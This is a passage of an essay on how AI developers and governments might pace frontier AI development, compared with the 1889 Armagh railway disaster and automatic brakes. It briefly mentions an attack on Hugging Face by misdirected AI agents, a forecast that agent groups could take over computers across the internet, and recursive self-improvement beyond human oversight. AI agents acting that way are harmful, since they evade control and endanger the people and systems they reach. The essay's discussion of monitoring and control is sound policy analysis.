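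Anthropic announced its delay on 30 November. It put off pre-training (the long first stage) until at least January, and Amodei stressed that no security incident had prompted the decision, according to Lotz (2026), *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that dozens of technical staff have moved to safety and security work, more than 100 others are due to join them, and Anthropic has found and fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems. That count is a poor guide to how serious the problems were, but it suggests at least that the company is making some use of the delay.

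Weeks earlier, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) had contrasted METR's finding that Anthropic's AI development had sped up with Amodei's calls to slow down. A company working at 1.9 times its old rate makes about 47 extra weeks' worth of progress in a year. Stopping all work for six weeks would cancel about 11 of those extra weeks, and Anthropic delayed only one stage of its work.

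### Pacing the frontier

The phrase "pacing the frontier" was in use by August, and an open letter took it as its title. Amodei adopted the phrase in September for a plan to slow the growth of AI capabilities without halting it. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that the Hugging Face attack had shown what a large group of misdirected agents might do. He worried that within six to 12 months a similar group could take over computers across the whole internet, but he offered no calculation for this forecast.

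Under the plan, each leading company would first give outside evaluators such as METR the kind of access its employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments because some such agreements are legally difficult for competitors to make. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, above all China.

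The evaluators are meant to prevent undetected cheating. Anthropic committed to this step at once and OpenAI followed. Both have let evaluators in, but TheZvi writes that neither has given them everything an employee can see, partly to protect trade secrets. The other steps are less advanced. The United States and China have set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which could help contain an accident but doesn't limit what either country builds.

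In November Amodei proposed a law for the largest developers. According to Diario TI, regulators could block a model's training, release or internal use if the risk was unacceptable. A company would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build the next one, except for safety work, and a government agency could extend the wait. The purpose is to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system builds its successor without human involvement.

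Anthropic has adopted a shorter version of the rule, with a 14-day wait. Amodei presents this and the training delay as experiments, not permanent commitments.

The mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thinks a 14-day wait is absurdly short. He had earlier compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's plan to slowing down to 50 km/h. After reading Amodei's new essay, he changed the 50 to 85, and he still wants the car to stop. He supposes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of models lie between the start of self-improvement and a critical level of capability, in which case the 14-day waits would add up to 84 days.

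Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, he expects great benefits from it, and he believes companies can build it safely. TheZvi replies that the United States has a large enough lead over China to take precautions, and that Amodei gives no reason for believing that safe development is possible. He also wants Amodei to say whether he would still oppose a pause that bound every country, which would separate the problem of competition from the question of whether stopping is a good idea at all.

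Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, argues that commercial strategy explains AI companies' talk of pacing development better than safety does. Companies may well have both motives. They are more likely to slow down if it is also good business, but they are also likely to speed up again when the business reasons change.

OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published an essay on the same day as Amodei's second one. Lotz reported that they proposed shared safety standards and limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence, with those limits revised over time. The heads of two fierce competitors were thus asking for rules that would bind both companies, as firms in a prisoner's dilemma should.

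President Trump opposes such limits. He said in late September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". Jensen Huang also rejects Amodei's approach. He is chief executive of Nvidia, which makes the chips most AI companies use for training and would sell fewer of them if its customers trained fewer models. In June 2025 Huang said that he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said about AI, and that safe development should happen in the open. Openness lets more people find faults, but it also makes a slowdown harder to enforce, since nobody can recall a model after its developer has published it for anyone to copy.

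### Agreements and laws

On 29 September Trump and six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Nvidia, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls and outside auditors, but the accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. A promise that companies can break without penalty doesn't change the numbers in the payoff table. It can still help if it makes cheating easier to detect, as honest auditors would.

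The European Union has the strongest legal powers so far to slow AI development. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, order a company to restrict or withdraw it, and fine the company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum fine would be €1.5 billion, which is enough to change companies' incentives in many competitions, though perhaps not in one for control of a whole industry. The rules mainly cover models that companies put on the European market, so they offer less protection against accidents during internal tests, such as the attack on Hugging Face.

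American states have acted before Congress. California requires large developers to publish their safety plans, and Illinois has passed a law on audits. An audit can reveal that a company has broken its own rules, but it won't slow development unless somebody can act on the result. TheZvi asks who would do the auditing and decide whether a company's assessment is good enough. He notes that Anthropic wrote one safety document to satisfy the Californian law and keeps a separate policy, and he expects less scrupulous companies to treat such paperwork as a game.

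The federal government might yet do more. In August the White House was planning to vet the most advanced models before their release, according to Siegler. Lotz reports that calls for restrictions are growing as the balance of power in Washington is about to shift. Amodei wants any federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, but others want it to override state laws. A weak federal law that overrode stronger state laws could leave AI development less restricted than it is now.

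### The Armagh disaster

On 12 June 1889 a train carrying about 940 people, many of them children on a Sunday school outing, left Armagh in the north of Ireland for the seaside. The driver had never driven the route. He objected that the train had 15 vehicles and his instructions allowed 13, but the station master dismissed his concern. The engine stalled on a steep hill about 200 yards from the top.

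The railway official in charge decided to take the train over the hill in two parts. The crew uncoupled the rear ten vehicles and left them on the slope, held by a hand brake and some stones under the wheels. When the front part started off, it rolled back a foot or so and nudged the detached vehicles. These ran down the hill for about a mile and a half and hit the next passenger train, which had left Armagh on schedule. Eighty people died and 260 were injured.

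The train had simple vacuum brakes on every carriage. The driver applied them by sucking air out of a pipe that ran the length of the train. When the crew uncoupled the rear carriages, they broke the pipe, air rushed in, and the brakes released. In an automatic vacuum brake, the vacuum holds the brakes off, so a broken pipe applies them. With automatic brakes, the carriages would almost certainly have stayed where they were.

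Railway inspectors at the Board of Trade, the government department responsible, had known this for years. In 1878 Major-General Hutchinson investigated another accident on the same company's line, in which a train had split and its two portions had collided. He told the company that automatic brakes would have prevented it. The company replied that it was only trying out the simple brake. It was still using the simple brake eleven years later, when Hutchinson investigated the Armagh accident.

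The Board of Trade could recommend automatic brakes but had no power to require them. Persuasion had worked better in England, where roughly 60 percent of passenger carriages had automatic brakes by 1889, than in Ireland, where only one engine and six vehicles did. On 30 August 1889, 79 days after the disaster, Parliament passed the Regulation of Railways Act, which allowed the Board to order every passenger railway to fit automatic brakes.

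John Brunner, a member of Parliament, argued during the debate that passengers would be safer if the government left such choices to the people who understood railways best. Opponents of AI regulation often reason the same way. At Armagh, the company's experts had had 11 years to act on a clear warning. After the railways complied with the Act, serious accidents caused by inadequate brakes stopped in Britain.

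### What carries over from railways to AI

The clearest parallel between AI and the railways is that people often adopt a known remedy only after a disaster. OpenAI had early warnings before the attack on Hugging Face, and it tightened its controls afterwards. Nobody died in that attack, so the AI industry got its warning with less harm than the railways did.

The figures for automatic brakes also support Amodei's argument that voluntary measures are not enough, because a single company that ignores them can endanger the public. Most English carriages already had automatic brakes when a train without them crashed at Armagh.

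One way to judge an AI safeguard is by whether, like an automatic train brake, it stops the system when part of the safeguard fails. A company's pledge to pause if it finds a serious problem resembles the simple brake, which works only while everything connecting the driver to the wheels is intact. Somebody has to notice the problem, tell the right people, and persuade them to accept the consequences of pausing. An automatic brake for an AI agent would cut off the agent's access to outside systems whenever its monitoring failed. The legal equivalent would be a rule that a company may not use a new model until an independent body has approved it, so the model would stay out of use if that body was confused or did not respond.

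The railway at Armagh kept trains apart by time, so a second, faster train could follow a slower one after 20 minutes whether or not the line was clear. The 1889 Act also let the Board of Trade require the block system, under which no train may enter a stretch of track until the one before has left it. Anthropic's 14-day wait resembles the older method because it ends on a fixed day, regardless of what anyone has learned about the model. Amodei's proposal to let an agency extend the wait is closer to the block system, and so is Koh and Sanguanmoo's adjustable speed limit.

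### Where the comparison fails

The railway companies could buy a brake that engineers had already tested and other lines were using. AI developers have some equivalents, such as limits on what an agent can access, but nobody has a proven method of making a highly capable agent keep to its instructions. Laws can require companies to install existing safeguards far more easily than they can make researchers discover new ones.

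AI also differs from a train, which has one track and one driver, because several leading companies in at least two rival countries are developing it, and each can see that the others are continuing. Parliament could impose rules on every railway in the United Kingdom at once, and no foreign railway stood to gain from it. A government that slows only its own AI companies has to consider what companies elsewhere will do, even if it decides, like TheZvi, that it can accept the delay.

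Stopping a train is usually safe if the brakes hold and the signals keep other trains away. Halting AI development, by contrast, would leave existing models in use with whatever faults they have, and stolen or published copies would stay in circulation, so the risk from operating them would keep accumulating. Switching off the systems that hospitals and businesses already rely on would be a separate step, and could itself cause accidents.

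Gravity pulled the runaway carriages at Armagh, and they would have kept going whatever anyone decided. AI development continues only because people keep buying chips, hiring researchers and starting training runs, so for now it fits Winner's idea of drift better than that of a technology that drives itself. It would be closer to a true runaway if AI systems could build their successors without human help. A company could still cut off the electricity, but its staff would have less time to notice that they should, and might understand less of what they were stopping.
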